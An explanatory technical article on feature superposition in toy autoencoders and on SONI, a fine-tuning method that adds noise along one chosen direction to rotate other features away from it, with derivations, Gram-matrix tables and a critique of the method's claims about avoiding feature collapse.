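# Separating neural network features that are active together by fine-tuning along chosen directions

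## What are feature directions, and why do they overlap?

Neural networks often represent a feature of their input, such as "is in French" or "mentions December", as a direction in the space of their internal numbers. Researchers use these directions to detect features and to change the network's behaviour. They strengthen a feature by pushing the network's internal state along its direction, or remove the feature by cutting the direction out. The directions overlap because a network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so a change aimed at one feature also affects others. Several methods try to address this through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further. Some turn other features away from a chosen direction, and others suppress the direction itself.

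Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers called activations. A list of m numbers is a vector, an arrow in a space of m dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and its feature direction is the vector along which the network represents it. The underlying assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that the activation vector is approximately the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*). A familiar sign of this is that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near the one for "queen".

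The hypothesis that each feature has a single direction has exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week and the months on circles, which take two dimensions, and other quantities along curves. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count these cases as limits on the hypothesis and leave open how common they are.

You get the dot product of two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. It equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The overlap of two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions.

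To read feature i from an activation vector h, take the dot product of h with the feature's direction wᵢ. Since h is itself a sum of directions, the reading splits into two parts:

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length (the norm) of its vector. The first part is the signal and the second is interference. Feature j interferes only when it is active and its direction overlaps with that of feature i, so even a heavy overlap causes no interference on inputs where feature j is absent.

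### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a network represents more than m features by using directions that overlap. These overlaps can be small in a large space. If 10,000 directions are spread evenly through 1,000 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.03. For any fixed nonzero limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. But even when each overlap is small, reading a feature's value along its direction can be inaccurate, because many other active features can each add a little interference.

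A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as "mentions December" is. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two sparse features in one dimension. One feature has direction +1 and the other −1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. A positive value means the first feature is active, and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active. At equal strength they cancel, and both look absent. If each feature is independently on (value 1) with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 the error is one tenth as large.

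It is harder to say how much of this carries over to language models. Shi and colleagues review work by Liu and colleagues, who treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and studied the language-model head, the last layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. If squared overlaps average 1/m, a geometric argument predicts that loss falls in inverse proportion to width (an exponent of 1). The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. This is decent support for overlapping directions in the head, but it doesn't cover the intermediate layers or the mechanism by which loss falls.

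### The toy model

The standard setting for studying overlap is the small autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and this one first compresses the input through a narrow middle layer. The setting is especially useful because the experimenter invents the features and so knows what they are.

The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then expands it again:

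h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The transpose of W is used to compute the readings, which is why people call the weights "tied". The bias b adds a constant to each reading. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

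The expected number of active features on one input, a, measures how crowded that input is better than the probability p alone. Here, a = np. With p = 0.05, five features give a = 0.25 and four hundred give a = 20. A LessWrong post, *SONI Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection*, also describes sparsity this way. SONI is a fine-tuning method that adds noise along one target direction, the direction chosen for separation.

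When features are dense (p near 1), Elhage and colleagues found that the model keeps the m most important features, makes them orthogonal and drops the rest. As features become sparser, the model stores more of them, but their directions overlap. A model without the ReLU never does this, however sparse the features are. Splitting the loss by the number of active features explains why. An input has k particular features active, and no others, with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so for small p the inputs with a single active feature dominate training. On those inputs, the ReLU sets all negative interference to zero, so it adds no error.

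### Five features in a plane

Suppose a model has five features (n = 5) in two dimensions (m = 2), all equally important and each active with probability p = 0.05. About 77% of inputs then have no active features, 20% have one and 2% have two or more. Elhage and colleagues found that the five feature directions form a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours, with a cosine of 0.31, and 144 degrees from the other two, with a cosine of −0.81. Gradient descent does not find the pentagon easily in two dimensions, so they had to fit each model several times and keep the best run.

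The arrangement also depends on how often each feature occurs. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, its vector shrank to zero and the pentagon became two pairs of opposite vectors.

The pentagon's vectors are slightly longer than 1 because a negative bias cuts off small positive interference, and the extra length makes up for the signal lost. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282 for the limit in which every input has exactly one active feature. Their loss formula gives the pentagon an average squared error of 0.016 at these values, compared with 0.067 for two opposite pairs with the fifth feature dropped and 0.20 for two orthogonal features with the other three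 dropped.

All the overlaps fit in one table, the Gram matrix WᵀW, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. For the trained pentagon, with the features numbered in order around it, the matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0.42 |
| **2** | 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| **3** | −1.11 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.11 |
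| **4** | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| **5** | 0.42 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0.42 | 1.37 |

The diagonal holds the squared lengths. An entry near 1 or above means that the model represents the feature, and an entry near 0 means that it doesn't. The off-diagonal entries measure interference, which is the amount that feature j, at full strength, adds to the reading of feature i. A feature orthogonal to all the others has zeros in its row and column except on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries are dot products, so dividing them by the product of the two features' lengths (here, 1.37) gives the cosines.

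Adding up the columns of the active features, then adding the bias and applying the ReLU, gives the model's output. With every active feature at the value 1:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (far apart) | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model does well when only one feature is active. If that is feature 1, the ReLU completely removes the large negative interference on features 3 and 4. The bias cancels the interference on the neighbouring features as long as feature 1 stays below about 0.67, and even when feature 1 is at full strength, only 0.14 remains.

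The filter no longer helps when two features are active, because the interference now falls on readings that should be positive. Neighbours inflate each other by about half. Features 1 and 3 cancel each other, and the output instead shows feature 2, which was never active. Errors also occur when the strengths differ. If feature 1 is at 1 and feature 3 is at 0.3, feature 1 comes out at 0.76 and feature 3 at zero. These large errors remain after training because they occur on only 2% of inputs. Real features often occur together in patterns, and overlap between such features can help reconstruction, as when "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas".

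### Finding a direction and acting on it

In the toy model, the feature directions are the columns of W, so we can read them directly. We have no such list for a language model. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can estimate its direction from labelled examples. Without one, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes a long list of coefficients from h, most of them zero, then multiplies each coefficient by its dictionary direction and adds up the results. It is trained to land close to h while using few nonzero coefficients. The dictionary directions are estimates of feature directions, and they can be wrong. The researcher sets the size of the dictionary, and Shi and colleagues document SAEs that split one feature over several entries or merge several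 features into one. One dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and neither figure is a count of the model's features. An SAE also leaves the network unchanged, so it describes the overlaps without removing them.

These overlaps matter when someone intervenes on the activation, for example by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature direction to it. In the pentagon, adding W₁ has exactly the same effect as switching feature 1 on, so the last row of the table above also shows how steering can go wrong. When only feature 3 is active, steering towards feature 1 removes feature 3 and produces feature 2 instead of feature 1.

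Erasure subtracts the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. If a feature's overlap with that direction is c, its reading before the bias falls by a share c². Erasing feature 1 reduces the readings of its neighbours by about 10% and those of the far features by 65%. With the bias included, feature 3 at full strength drops from 1.09 to 0.19, even though the erasure targeted only feature 1. Because the overlap is squared, a feature pointing opposite to the erased direction loses as much as one pointing along it.

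The pentagon is an extreme case. At an overlap of 0.03, typical of evenly spread directions in 1,000 dimensions, erasing one feature lowers another's reading by about a thousandth. But related features in a language model tend to cluster, so the concern is pairs that overlap more than this. The SONI post gives "deception" and "bioweapons knowledge" as examples of concepts one might want to erase or steer without damaging others.

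Fine-tuning can have two different effects. It can rotate the other features until they are orthogonal to the target direction, while the target feature keeps its length. The network then still represents the concept, and a later edit along the direction doesn't affect the other features. Or it can suppress the target feature, so that the network stops representing the concept or stops using it. Suppression need not move any other feature, and it may damage those that relied on the same direction. In both cases, the off-diagonal entries in the target's row and column of the Gram matrix go to zero, because a dot product is zero when the vectors are orthogonal or when one of them has shrunk to zero. Only the target's diagonal entry, which is its squared length, distinguishes the two effects, because it shrinks under suppression but not under rotation.

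Rotating features away from each other also requires enough dimensions. In the plane, only one line is orthogonal to the target, so the pentagon's other four features would all have to lie on that line to avoid overlapping with the target. The ReLU can keep two features on a line distinct if they point in opposite directions, but features that point the same way are always read as active together.

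## How can injected noise turn features away from one direction?

SONI is meant to rotate other features away from the target direction without changing the target feature's length. During fine-tuning, it keeps the loss function the same but adds random noise along the target direction, only to activations that overlap with that direction. This noise disturbs the reading of any feature that overlaps with the target, which raises the reconstruction error. Gradient descent can lower the error by rotating the feature until the noise no longer affects it.

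### The procedure

In the toy model, the method has five steps:

1. Train the model in the usual way until its loss stops falling.
2. Choose a target feature t, preferably one with large off-diagonal entries in its row of the Gram matrix. Divide its vector by its length to get the unit vector v = Wₜ/‖Wₜ‖. This vector stays fixed from here on, even if Wₜ changes.
3. For each training input, compute the activation h = Wx and its cosine with the target direction, c = (h · v)/‖h‖.
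4. Draw a random number z with mean 0 and variance 1, and add noise along v to get h̃ = h + s f(c) z v. The constant s sets the overall scale of the noise, and f(c), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of it this input receives.
5. Compute the output from h̃ instead of h, and update W and b by gradient descent on the same squared error as before.

Because v stays fixed, the experimenter can compare it with the current Wₜ at any point. The method has failed if Wₜ turns away from v (target drift) or shrinks until the model no longer represents the feature (norm collapse).

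Outside the toy model, one could estimate v with a difference-of-means probe, which is the average activation on inputs that have the feature minus the average on inputs that don't. The SONI post reports that this works equally well in the toy model, as expected, because the toy features occur independently. The other features contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel, which leaves a multiple of Wₜ. In real text, "mentions December" and "mentions Christmas" occur together, so the difference for one would include some of the other.

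The cosine c in step 3 is between the whole activation h and the target. If only feature i is active, with strength xᵢ, then h = xᵢWᵢ and c is the overlap between feature i and the target. If several features are active, h points somewhere between their directions, and c may differ from every one of their overlaps with the target. If no feature is active, h is zero and has no direction, so counting its cosine as zero means these inputs get no noise.

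### The noise function

The function f is piecewise linear. The table shows a reconstruction based on the SONI post's description, with the peaks scaled to 1. Here q is the position of the peak on the positive side, which lies at a high cosine, and α and β set the widths of two flat regions.

| Cosine c | Share of noise f(c) |
|---|---|
| from −1 to −α | falls from 1 to 0 |
| from −α to α | 0 |
| from α to q | rises from 0 to 1 |
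| from q to 1 − β | falls from 1 to 0 |
| from 1 − β to 1 | 0 |

An activation that points along the target (c = 1) gets no noise, because noise there would only corrupt the reading of the target feature. An orthogonal activation (c = 0) gets none either, because there is nothing to correct and noise would change the reading of the target feature on inputs where that feature is absent.

The function is largest at c = −1 because the toy model readily stores features in opposite pairs, and erasing one feature in a pair also erases the other. A function that was large only for positive overlap would leave these pairs in place.

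The flat regions are meant to stop vectors from oscillating around the places where the noise should vanish. A larger α also lets more overlap remain, and the SONI post settles on α = 0.

### Why a feature that is active alone rotates

The cosine depends on the direction of h and not on its length. Moving h a little way along itself therefore leaves c unchanged, so the gradient of c cannot have any component along h. The algebra agrees:

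∂c/∂h = v/‖h‖ − (h · v) h/‖h‖³

h · ∂c/∂h = (h · v)/‖h‖ − (h · v) ‖h‖²/‖h‖³ = c − c = 0

The gradient of f(c) is the slope f′(c) times this vector, so it is orthogonal to h as well.

If feature i is active alone, h points along Wᵢ, and this part of the gradient is orthogonal to Wᵢ too. A small step at right angles to a vector turns it but hardly changes its length. For example, a step of 1% of the vector's length makes it 0.005% longer. The gradient of c with respect to Wᵢ is the same whether the feature is barely active or at full strength. A weak feature gives a short h, whose direction is easier to change, but a change in Wᵢ also moves h by less, and these two effects cancel.

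A single draw of z can push the vector either way, but the average push over many draws is towards less noise. The slope of f determines which direction reduces the noise. For a cosine between α and q, less noise means a smaller cosine, so the feature turns towards a right angle with the target. For a negative cosine below −α, the feature also turns towards a right angle, as its cosine rises towards zero.

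Above q, the slope reverses, so turning towards the target reduces a feature's noise. This helps to hold the target feature in place, but it also pulls any other feature that starts above q towards the target. A feature exactly opposite v (c = −1) receives the most noise but no push to turn. This is because the length of ∂c/∂h is sin θ/‖h‖, where θ is the angle between h and v, and sin θ is zero when θ is 180°. Something else has to move the feature slightly out of line before the noise can turn it.

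### Is the force purely rotational?

The SONI post concludes from this gradient that the noise exerts a "purely rotational" force on the feature vectors. But the argument covers only the weights' effect on the loss through f(c). In a tied-weight model, the same weights also act on the noise after it has been added, because the model reads feature i by taking the dot product of Wᵢ with the noisy activation h̃.

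The following derivation, which the SONI post does not contain, includes both routes. Take an output i in the ReLU's linear range, meaning that its value stays positive with or without the noise. Let eᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ be its error without noise. The noise shifts the output by s f(c) z (Wᵢ · v). Averaging the squared error over z gives:

E[(eᵢ − s f(c) z (Wᵢ · v))²] = eᵢ² + s² f(c)² (Wᵢ · v)²

The cross term disappears because z has mean 0, and z² averages to 1. Multiplying by the importance Iᵢ and adding up all the outputs in the linear range gives the average extra loss on one input:

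extra loss = s² f(c)² Σ Iᵢ (Wᵢ · v)²

So, on average, the noise has the same effect as adding a loss term that penalizes overlap with v.

If feature i is active alone and only its own output is above zero, the extra loss is s² Iᵢ f(c)² ℓ² c², where ℓ is the length of Wᵢ and Wᵢ · v = ℓc. Because this loss depends on ℓ, the force is not purely rotational, and gradient descent can lower the loss by shortening Wᵢ as well as by turning it.

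The noise both shortens and turns a feature's vector, in proportions that depend on the overlap. With α = 0, f grows in proportion to the size of the cosine up to either peak, so the extra loss is proportional to ℓ²c⁴. The ratio of shortening to turning in the push is then |c|/(2 sin θ), which is about 0.015 at a cosine of 0.03. It is 0.16 for the pentagon's neighbouring features, with a cosine of 0.31, and 0.69 for the far ones, at −0.81. At exactly −1, the noise only shortens the vector. "Purely rotational" is therefore a good approximation for small overlaps but a poor one for the large overlaps that SONI is meant to remove.

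The same formula implies that the turning push shrinks roughly as the cube of the cosine overlap, so a feature with an overlap of 0.03 gets about a thousandth of the push it would get at 0.3. SONI should therefore act mainly on the largest overlaps and barely change the small ones. This limitation matters little because the danger to erasure comes mostly from strongly overlapping pairs.

### The pressure on the target's own length

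The sum in the extra loss runs over every output in the linear range, which can include the target's own output. The target's term is Iₜ(Wₜ · v)². At the start of fine-tuning, the target vector lies along v, so this term equals Iₜ‖Wₜ‖². A small rotation barely changes the term, but shortening the vector reduces it.

When the target feature is active alone, f is zero and there is no such pressure. The pressure arises when the activation has a different cosine with v and the target's output is still above zero. The pentagon from the previous section, with feature 1 as the target and all importances equal to 1, shows when this happens. The figures follow from the derivation above and hold when the noise is too small to switch any output on or off.

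| Feature active alone | Outputs above zero | Extra loss, divided by s² f(c)² | Share from the target's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a neighbour), at 0.5 | 2 | 0.13 | none |
| 2 (a neighbour), at 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2.40 | 57% |
| 3 (far from the target), at 0.5 | 3 | 0.90 | none |
| 3 (far from the target), at 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1.92 | none |

When a neighbour is at half strength, the negative bias keeps the target's output at zero, so the noise acts only on the feature that should move. At full strength, the neighbour's interference exceeds the bias and switches on the target's output. That output has the largest dot product with v, so it accounts for more than half of the extra loss. Much of the pressure then acts on the length of the target vector, which SONI was supposed to preserve.

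The reconstruction error counteracts the shortening, because Wₜ must be long enough for the model to reproduce the target feature when it is active. The final length is a balance between these two effects. This fits the SONI post's observation that the target vector gets steadily shorter as the noise scale rises, which would be hard to explain if the force only rotated vectors. The exposure is greatest when the target is active together with another feature, because the target's output is then well above zero while the cosine is usually between 0 and 1.

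### Why the noise has to have a direction

SONI grew out of experiments with noise in every direction, which showed that the size of the noise could control how much superposition the toy model used. Its developers compared additive, multiplicative and rotational noise, and chose additive noise because it worked about as well as rotational noise with a fraction of the computation.

Undirected noise cannot single out one feature, and the derivation gives a second reason to add noise along one direction instead. If the noise has the same scale s along every axis, the extra loss in the linear range is s² Σ Iᵢ‖Wᵢ‖², which depends on the lengths of the vectors but not on the angles between them. Such noise can therefore affect overlap only indirectly, through the ReLU's threshold or by making the model drop features whose storage now adds more loss than it removes. If the noise is only along v,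 the extra loss depends directly on each feature vector's angle to v.

The tied weights matter here too. In a network with separate weights for writing features into the activation and reading them out, the noise penalises how strongly the output responds to movement along v. The network could reduce that response by rotating the features it writes, or by changing only the later weights so that they ignore v on the inputs that receive noise. In the second case, the features would still overlap with the target in the activation, which would interfere with any edit that relied on them being separate there. The network could also make its activations larger and its later weights smaller, so that noise of a fixed size had less effect. The toy model has neither alternative to rotation, because it uses the same vector to write and read each feature.

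The rotational route also requires fine-tuning to compute gradients through f(c). If the software treated f(c) as a constant, the toy model's features would still turn, because the reading weights are also the feature directions. But in a network with separate reading weights, the noise would not, on average, push the features to turn, at least in the linear range.

### Shared noise and independent noise

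Researchers used noise to shape representations long before SONI. In *Noise to Extract Independent Causes*, Charles and Fyfe (1999) added noise to the threshold functions of a small network that learned from images without labels. By adjusting the noise, they could make the number of responding outputs match the number of significant underlying factors in the images.

Bishop showed in 1995 that training on slightly noisy inputs approximately adds a penalty on the squared sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. SONI's extra loss is the same kind of penalty, applied to only one direction in an internal layer.

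This approximation leaves out what happens at a ReLU's threshold. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with 10,000 hidden neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. As the noise increased, fewer neurons were active on each image, although none became permanently inactive. Training with the sensitivity penalty alone did not have this effect.

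Their explanation is that noise can switch on a neuron that should be off, but the ReLU stops noise from pushing its output below zero, so the neuron's average output rises. Training reduces this error by giving neurons strongly negative biases, which keep them far below the threshold until something they respond to appears. The same should happen to the toy model's outputs under SONI. In the pentagon, a neighbour at half strength leaves the target's input to the ReLU at only −0.07, so moderate noise would sometimes switch the target's output on, and training would tend to change the target's length or bias in response.

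Bricken and colleagues also derived a term closer to SONI's purpose. All the hidden neurons receive the same noisy image, so two neurons with similar incoming weights make similar errors. If their outgoing weights add these errors together, the reconstruction gets worse. Noise therefore pushes neurons towards incoming weights that have low cosine similarity with each other.

Noise can also have the opposite effect. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise*, studied noise that multiplies each unit's activation by its own random number with a mean of 1. The most familiar example is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. They argued that such noise makes the activations of different units more correlated. (They call these activations "features"; correlation between them is not the same as overlap between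 feature directions.)

Training for a clean signal favours redundant units because averaging reduces independent errors. Suppose the next layer adds two units with equally strong signals, each multiplied by independent noise of variance σ². If the signals are uncorrelated with mean zero, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is 1/σ². If both units carry the same signal, the ratio doubles to 2/σ², because the signals add directly while the noise partly cancels.

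Zhang and colleagues measured only a slight rise in correlation in image-recognition networks. They then blocked the gradient through the noise, so that training could no longer raise the correlation to reduce the noise. They also normalised each unit's activations, because training could otherwise overcome the noise by making them larger. With these changes, correlations fell below those of a network trained without noise. The error on CIFAR-10 was 4.05% without noise, 3.76% with ordinary multiplicative noise and 3.41% with the modified version. In LSTMs, an older type of language model, average correlations stayed below 0.1 even with dropout, so noise does not produce strong correlations in every network.

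Whether the units share their noise can reconcile these two results. Redundancy helps when each unit has its own noise, because the errors average out, but it hurts when the same noise reaches several units, because the errors add up. SONI's noise is shared, because one random number z disturbs every reading that overlaps with v. *ASNI* (2019) falls between these cases. It generalises dropout to noise that follows a joint distribution across units, either fixed in advance or estimated during training, and reports better accuracy in simple networks. SONI's effect on overlap therefore depends on how the noise is structured, and evidence from dropout doesn't carry over.

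Dropout illustrates a different risk, that a network may become robust to noise without reorganising as intended. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, then removed units one after another. Networks that had memorised random labels kept their accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, they were much more sensitive to further removals than networks trained on true labels. The paper's explanation is that a network can copy information into just enough other directions to withstand the noise it was trained with. Under SONI, a large network might likewise give a feature a second, protected direction and keep the overlapping one.

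*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) also injects noise during fine-tuning, but its purpose is to reduce inaccurate statements. It injects the noise adaptively, based on a signal-to-noise ratio. Such training could make a model more accurate without moving any of its feature directions apart, so this work isn't evidence for SONI.

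Adversarial training, a more closely related method, replaces random noise with small input changes chosen to cause the largest error. Overlapping features make such attacks easier, because small effects on many features can add up to a large total interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in toy models. The trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, and the paper suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps may matter as well as their total amount.

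The effect may not hold in general. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate a layer's number of effective features, which is how many neurons it would need to carry its features without interference. By this measure, adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding relative to the network's capacity, but could increase the number of effective features when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare.

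## How well does noise injection separate an isolated feature?

Most of the original tests of SONI used sparse inputs, where the target feature is usually active alone. In these tests, SONI leaves the target orthogonal or nearly orthogonal to every other feature that the model still represents. But the smallest model stops representing two of its five features in the process.

### Five features in two dimensions

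The developers first trained a toy model with five features in two dimensions until the feature directions formed a pentagon. They numbered the features from most to least important and chose feature 3 as the target. After fine-tuning with noise, feature 3 was orthogonal to features 1 and 5. The vectors of features 2 and 4 had shrunk to zero, so the model no longer represented them.

The model had to drop two features because only one line in the plane is orthogonal to the target, and the ReLU can separate at most two features on that line, one in each direction. Importance alone did not determine which features it dropped, because it kept feature 5, the least important, and dropped feature 2.

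A measure called feature dimensionality shows where the space went. Elhage and colleagues define it as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², summed over all j including i,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ divided by its length. It is 1 for a feature that is orthogonal to all the others, and it falls as other features share its direction. The values for all the features can add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, as Shi and colleagues explain. In the pentagon, each feature has 2/5 of a dimension, for a total of 2. After fine-tuning, the target has a whole dimension, and the two survivors, now pointing in opposite directions, have half a dimension each. The total is still 2. SONI gave the target an extra 3/5 of a dimension, all of it taken from the other features.

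This raises the average squared reconstruction error from 0.016 for the pentagon to 0.133, assuming one active feature per input and equal importances, because the model outputs zero for two of the five features. Placing another feature opposite the target would let the model represent four features and halve the error, but SONI's noise is strongest at a cosine of −1 to prevent this.

The SONI post nevertheless describes the loss of performance as minimal. The difference may be partly one of scale, since sparse inputs make every average error small. At p = 0.05, dropping two equally important features adds about 0.033 to the squared error per input, which is about 40% of the error of a model that always outputs zero (0.083).

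In two dimensions, it is doubtful whether SONI's protection is worth the features it loses. Erasing one feature of the original pentagon, with the others at full strength, removes about 12% of the output of each of its two neighbours and about 82% of the output of each of the two far features, a total loss of about 1.9 features. SONI completely protects the features it keeps, but it loses two whole features even if nobody erases anything.

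### The claim to avoid collapse

During fine-tuning, the developers measured separation by the largest cosine between the target and any other feature, and by the sum of the squared cosines. This sum is the total of the shares c² that the other features' readings would lose if the target were erased, and it is 1.5 for the pentagon. The developers also watched for norm collapse and target drift, and recorded the training and test errors.

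In the five-feature run, the largest cosine fell nearly to zero while the target's length stayed steady. The post concludes that SONI separates features "without issues of magnitude scaling / collapse". That conclusion is fair for the target vector at a well-chosen noise scale, but it is not true of features 2 and 4.

The separation measures can hide this kind of loss. The largest cosine covers only features whose vectors exceed a minimum length, so a feature that shrinks far enough drops out of the calculation. The sum of squared cosines has a similar weakness if it skips features that the model no longer represents. Losing a feature can therefore improve the score as much as turning its vector away from the others would. The diagonal of the Gram matrix shows the loss, and counting the features represented before and after fine-tuning would make it obvious.

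### How much noise to use

When the developers varied the noise scale s (σ in the post), the largest cosine was high with too little noise, low across a broad middle range and higher again with too much. But test error and the target's length got steadily worse as the noise increased. The target's direction did not change at any setting.

The bottom of the U-shaped curve is flat, so adding noise there improves separation by almost nothing but still lowers accuracy and shortens the target. The developers therefore chose the smallest noise scale at the bottom of the curve. The steady target length in the five-feature run depends on this choice and is not guaranteed by the method. Setting α, the width of the noise-free region around a right angle, to zero had almost no effect on the target's length.

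Finding the bottom of the U requires knowing the directions of all the features that might overlap with the target. These directions are known in a toy model, but in a language model they would be estimates, and any feature left out would not affect the curve.

### The cost of reserving a direction

How much space does it take to give one feature a direction of its own? The Welch bound gives a way to estimate this. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the mean squared cosine between two different vectors is at least

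(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal axes. They add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is n because every vector has length 1. At most m of them are nonzero, because the vectors lie in m dimensions. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. This sum is at least n²/m, the value it takes when m eigenvalues all equal n/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m, and dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the bound.

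For the pentagon, n = 5 and m = 2, so the bound is 3/(2 × 4) = 0.375. Shi and colleagues show that the pentagon meets this bound exactly, so no arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has a lower average squared overlap.

If the target has one dimension to itself, the other n − 1 features have to fit into m − 1 dimensions. The bound on their mean squared cosine is then (n − m)/((m − 1)(n − 2)). In the five-feature model, the other four features lie on a line, so every pair has a squared cosine of 1. The table shows how quickly this added overlap shrinks as models grow. The first four rows use sizes that Elhage and colleagues trained, and the last is an illustration.

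| Features (n) | Dimensions (m) | Bound for all features | Bound for the others, with one dimension reserved | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.375 | 1 | 167% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.208 | 32% |
| 80 | 20 | 0.0380 | 0.0405 | 6.6% |
| 400 | 30 | 0.0309 | 0.0321 | 3.7% |
| 1600 | 400 | 0.00188 | 0.00188 | 0.3% |

The heavy losses in the pentagon are therefore mostly due to its small size. With 400 dimensions, no feature has to be dropped for geometric reasons, because the other features can make room by moving very slightly closer together.

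The Welch bound does not predict the loss, though. It treats a cosine of −1 the same as a cosine of 1, so it cannot show that two of the four features on a line can survive. It also describes the best possible arrangement, which fine-tuning may not find.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), by Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, studies the toy model's ReLU readout for features that are either on or off. The largest overlap between any two vectors, ignoring sign, must be at least the square root of the mean bound. Only evenly spread vectors whose overlaps are all equal in size reach this minimum. For five vectors in a plane, the minimum is 0.61, and the pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81. For 1600 vectors in 400 dimensions, the minimum is 0.043.

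Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that, if the features are sparse enough, the readout can identify exactly which ones are active with high probability. The required sparsity depends on the overlaps and on how much W can stretch its input. In the best arrangement for the last row of the table, reserving a dimension raises the squared stretch only from 4.00 to 4.01, so it should also weaken this guarantee only slightly.

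In the same illustrative model, reserving a dimension for each of 10 features would raise the bound for the rest by 3%, and doing so for 100 features would raise it by 42%. SONI was tested on only one target at a time. Separating several targets in sequence might also undo the earlier separations. In the five-feature model, the pentagon has a lower error than SONI's arrangement without noise, so later training without noise along the first target could bring the overlaps back.

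### Larger models

The developers repeated the experiment with 20, 400 and 1600 features and report that SONI separated the target at every size. In the Gram matrices after fine-tuning, the target's row and column are nearly clear. The larger models needed longer training, but the same noise settings worked at every size. Fine-tuning used half the original learning rate and half the original number of steps.

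To keep the models comparable, the developers held the expected number of active features, a, constant as n grew, so each feature became rarer. At a = 0.25, for example, each of 1600 features would be active on one input in 6400. These runs test whether the method works in larger models. The developers varied the expected number of active features in a separate sweep.

Larger models also start with less overlap to remove, as the SONI post acknowledges. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), typical overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/√m when a model stores many more features than its m dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, includes an optional step that pushes feature directions apart, but reports that random directions in large spaces were nearly orthogonal before this step.

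A target among 1600 random directions in 400 dimensions typically has an overlap of 0.05 with another feature, and its largest overlap is usually around 0.18. Erasing the target would lower even the most affected feature's reading by only about 3%. A small cosine at the end of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of separation unless it is compared with the cosine at the start.

The developers chose targets with large overlaps, which is sensible for a method meant to remove them, but the results may not describe an average feature. Measuring the effect on an average feature would require picking targets at random and fine-tuning a second copy of each model without noise, to separate the effect of the noise from that of further training.

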